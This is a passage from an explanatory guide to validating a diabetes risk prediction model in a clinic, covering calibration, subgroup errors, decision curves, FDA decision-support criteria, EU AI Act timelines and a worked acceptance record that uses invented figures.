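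A simple correction is to subtract 0.7 from everyone's log-odds, which changes the formula's starting value from −3 to −3.7. The last column of the table shows the result. The invented patient's risk falls from 50% to 33%, but her SHAP values stay at 2.0 and 1.0 because the all-normal woman's log-odds fall by the same amount. Attributions of this kind therefore couldn't have revealed the error, and neither could the AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions.

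The clinic chose the 0.7 to fit these same women, so the close match in the last column does not test the correction. The clinic needs to check the corrected formula on other patients.

### Results for subgroups

Good calibration overall can hide opposite errors in different groups. Suppose half of the clinic's 2,000 women were under 45:

| | Under 45 | 45 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,000 | 1,000 |
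| Cases predicted by the corrected formula | 86 | 114 |
| Cases observed | 60 | 140 |
| Flagged women who developed diabetes | 45 of 250 (18%) | 115 of 360 (32%) |
| Unflagged women who developed diabetes | 15 of 750 (2%) | 25 of 640 (4%) |

The formula has no term for age, so it overestimates the younger women's risk and underestimates the older women's. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same glucose and BMI get the same prediction and the same faithful explanation. A careful doctor could notice from an explanation that age is missing, but would need data on patient outcomes to know how much the omission matters.

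A clinic should choose its subgroups before looking at the results. If it tests 20 groups, it can expect about one to look badly calibrated by chance. Estimates for small groups are also very uncertain. In a group of 50 women with five cases, the 95% range for the true risk is roughly 3% to 22%, so the clinic learns very little from finding "no difference" in such a group.

### Decision curves

Calibration shows whether the percentages are right, but the clinic also needs to know whether acting on them is worthwhile. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision-curve analysis for this purpose in 2006. It starts from the lowest risk at which the clinic would act. A clinic that offers a place on a prevention programme at a risk of 10% is in effect willing to make nine unnecessary offers to reach one woman who would otherwise develop diabetes. The net benefit is

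net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t).

Here TP is the number of women correctly flagged, FP the number wrongly flagged, N the number of women and t the threshold. With the formula at a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 160/2,000 − (450/2,000) × (1/9) = 0.055, or 5.5 per 100 women. This is equivalent to reaching 5.5 future cases per 100 women with no unnecessary offers.

A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to the results of making an offer to everyone and to nobody. An offer to nobody always scores 0. These are the figures per 100 women at the general clinic:

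| Threshold | Offer to everyone | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 25% | −20 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 40% | −50 | −2.3 | 0 |

At thresholds of 10% and 25%, the formula is clearly useful and the poor calibration makes no difference, because both versions flag the same women. At 40%, the original formula does harm. It estimates a 50% risk for 420 women, so the clinic would make them all an offer, although only a third of them would develop diabetes. The corrected formula estimates their risk at 33% and flags nobody.

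Decision curves assume that reaching someone who would develop diabetes helps them, which only trials can show. They also assume that doctors follow the model, but experiments show that they often don't.

### The FDA's independent-review condition

In the United States, decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria in a law of December 2016. The FDA's current reading of them is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. The software must

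1. not analyse medical images or signals,
2. work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines,
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it, and
4. let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

A diabetes model that uses a laboratory glucose result could meet the first two criteria. The FDA counts a single result as medical information, but it treats repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that uses them is a device. One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software takes glucose results and a diagnosis of prediabetes and lists possible next steps, such as more frequent visits.

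A single risk figure is less straightforward. The FDA regards a specific output as failing the third criterion, but does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its example is a program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, slides from an FDA webinar, explain that a version predicting events in the next 24 hours would fail the fourth criterion because the doctor would have too little time to review it. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not defined "time-critical", but a five-year diabetes forecast is unlikely to count as such. A model that gives recommendations directly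 to patients counts as a device in any case.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling clinicians in plain language:

- what the software is for and which patients it suits
- which inputs it needs and how to obtain them
- how the developer built and validated it, and on whose data
- what is missing or unexpected in this patient's record

It adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary, so an opaque model can qualify in principle.

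The condition depends on the stated basis being true. A doctor who reads that blood pressure contributed to the 50% risk has not reviewed the basis for it. But the FDA does not ask developers to test explanations against the model. It mentions usability testing, which can show that doctors understand an explanation but not that it is correct. Developers also have an incentive to supply a convincing explanation, because software that meets the criteria is exempt from device regulation.

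### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an independent body has to assess the device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment, so a diabetes model sold to clinics in the EU would probably be high-risk.

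Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the clinic to interpret their output and use it properly. The developer's instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. Under Article 26, the clinic must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority.

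None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where product law can replace some of the Act's duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III |
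| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, including older ones |

According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act where most of its duties don't apply directly. The final text kept them under both the Act and device law. The Commission can still limit the duties in Articles 13 and 14 where device law gives at least equal protection, so exactly what those duties will require for a diabetes model is not settled.

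A model already on the market before August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities face a 2030 deadline. Clinics that buy such a model may therefore wait years for the legal protections. Clinics must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus removed any obligation to ensure a particular level of understanding.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. But it applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, so the use of a high-risk medical device in a patient's care does not by itself create this right. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is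 eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A public body that used a diabetes score to ration places on a prevention programme might therefore have to give a rejected patient an explanation.

### What the rules leave out

TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. Its 27 items cover matters such as missing data, corrections for unbalanced outcomes, calibration and results for key subgroups. Researchers follow it voluntarily or because a journal requires it. It helps a clinic see what a developer did, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for model quality, so a fully reported model can still be bad.

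None of these documents expressly requires a test of faithfulness. The FDA's fourth criterion and Article 13 are meant to help people review or interpret a model's output, which suggests that a false explanation would make either harder to satisfy. But neither specifies a measure of faithfulness or a minimum score, so a clinic that wants faithful explanations has to ask the seller for the tests, preferably in the contract.

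### An acceptance record for the invented model

Before using the model, a clinic can bring all this evidence together in a short record. It should set the requirements before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust them to let the model pass. The following record is for the invented formula at the general clinic, and its figures are also invented. A second site supplied the new patients for checking the correction.

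| Evidence | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No zeros in place of missing values; outcomes recorded after the inputs | Met, after the clinic excluded 38 women with no glucose result |
| External validation | At least 100 local cases of diabetes | Met: 200 cases among 2,000 women |
| Calibration | Predicted cases within 15% of observed cases | Original formula failed (325 against 200). Corrected formula passed at the second site (121 against 126) |
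| Subgroups | The same limit in each age group | Not met: 86 against 60 under 45, and 114 against 140 at 45 or over |
| Decision curve | At a threshold of 10%, better than an offer to everyone or to nobody | Met: 5.5 per 100 women, against 0 for both |
| Faithfulness | Rerunning the model confirms every statement in the explanation | Met: 33% falls to 4% with normal glucose and 11% with a BMI under 30, and does not change with normal blood pressure |
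| Medical sense | Risk never falls as glucose or BMI rises | Met, but risk jumps at a glucose of 140 and a BMI of 30 |
| Effect on doctors | They accept less wrong advice with the explanation than without it | Not met: 70% with it, 68% without |

The clinic accepts the corrected formula for one year to choose which women to offer a place on the prevention programme. Staff may not use it to diagnose diabetes or to refuse a place to a woman whose doctor recommends one. The formula's failure on age is tolerable for this purpose because, at a threshold of 10%, the offers are right on average in both age groups. Flagged women under 45 had a risk of 18%, and unflagged women of 45 or over had a risk of 4%. The developer must add age to the formula before the year ends.

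Doctors may use the explanation to check the recorded values and to see what the formula left out. They may not treat it as evidence that the prediction is right, because it did not help them reject wrong advice. They also may not tell patients that it shows what causes their risk.

**Wording shown to clinicians.** For the invented patient, the screen reads:

> This woman's estimated risk of developing diabetes within five years is 33%. Of 420 women at this clinic with high glucose and a BMI of 30 or more, 140 developed it. The estimate tends to be too high for women under 45 and too low for older women. The formula used her two-hour glucose (160 mg/dL) and BMI (34), but not her blood pressure (92 mmHg diastolic), family history or medicines. It would give an estimate of 4% for a woman with the same BMI but normal glucose, and 11% for one with the same glucose but a BMI under 30. These figures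 do not predict the effect of treatment.

**Events that trigger a new review:**

- The developer changes the formula, the explanation software or its reference values.
- The laboratory changes its glucose test, or the clinic starts using HbA1c instead.
- The clinic begins to serve a different population, or another clinic wants to use the model.
- Places on the programme run short, so that the score would decide who is refused.
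- The share of women flagged, 30.5% in the validation, falls below 25% or rises above 36% over 300 consecutive patients.
- A doctor reports an explanation that contradicts the patient's record or medical knowledge, and rerunning the model does not resolve it.
- Observed cases differ from predicted cases by more than 15% once enough women have been followed up.

The clinic monitors the share of women flagged because it would otherwise wait five years to learn that something had gone wrong. A sudden change could mean that missing glucose results are being entered into the formula as zeros again. If the prevention programme works, fewer of the flagged women will develop diabetes, and the formula will seem to overestimate their risk when the clinic compares predicted with observed cases. Lowering the predictions would then take places away from the women the programme was helping. The clinic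 should therefore record who attended and check the formula separately among women who did not, although they may differ in other ways from those who did.
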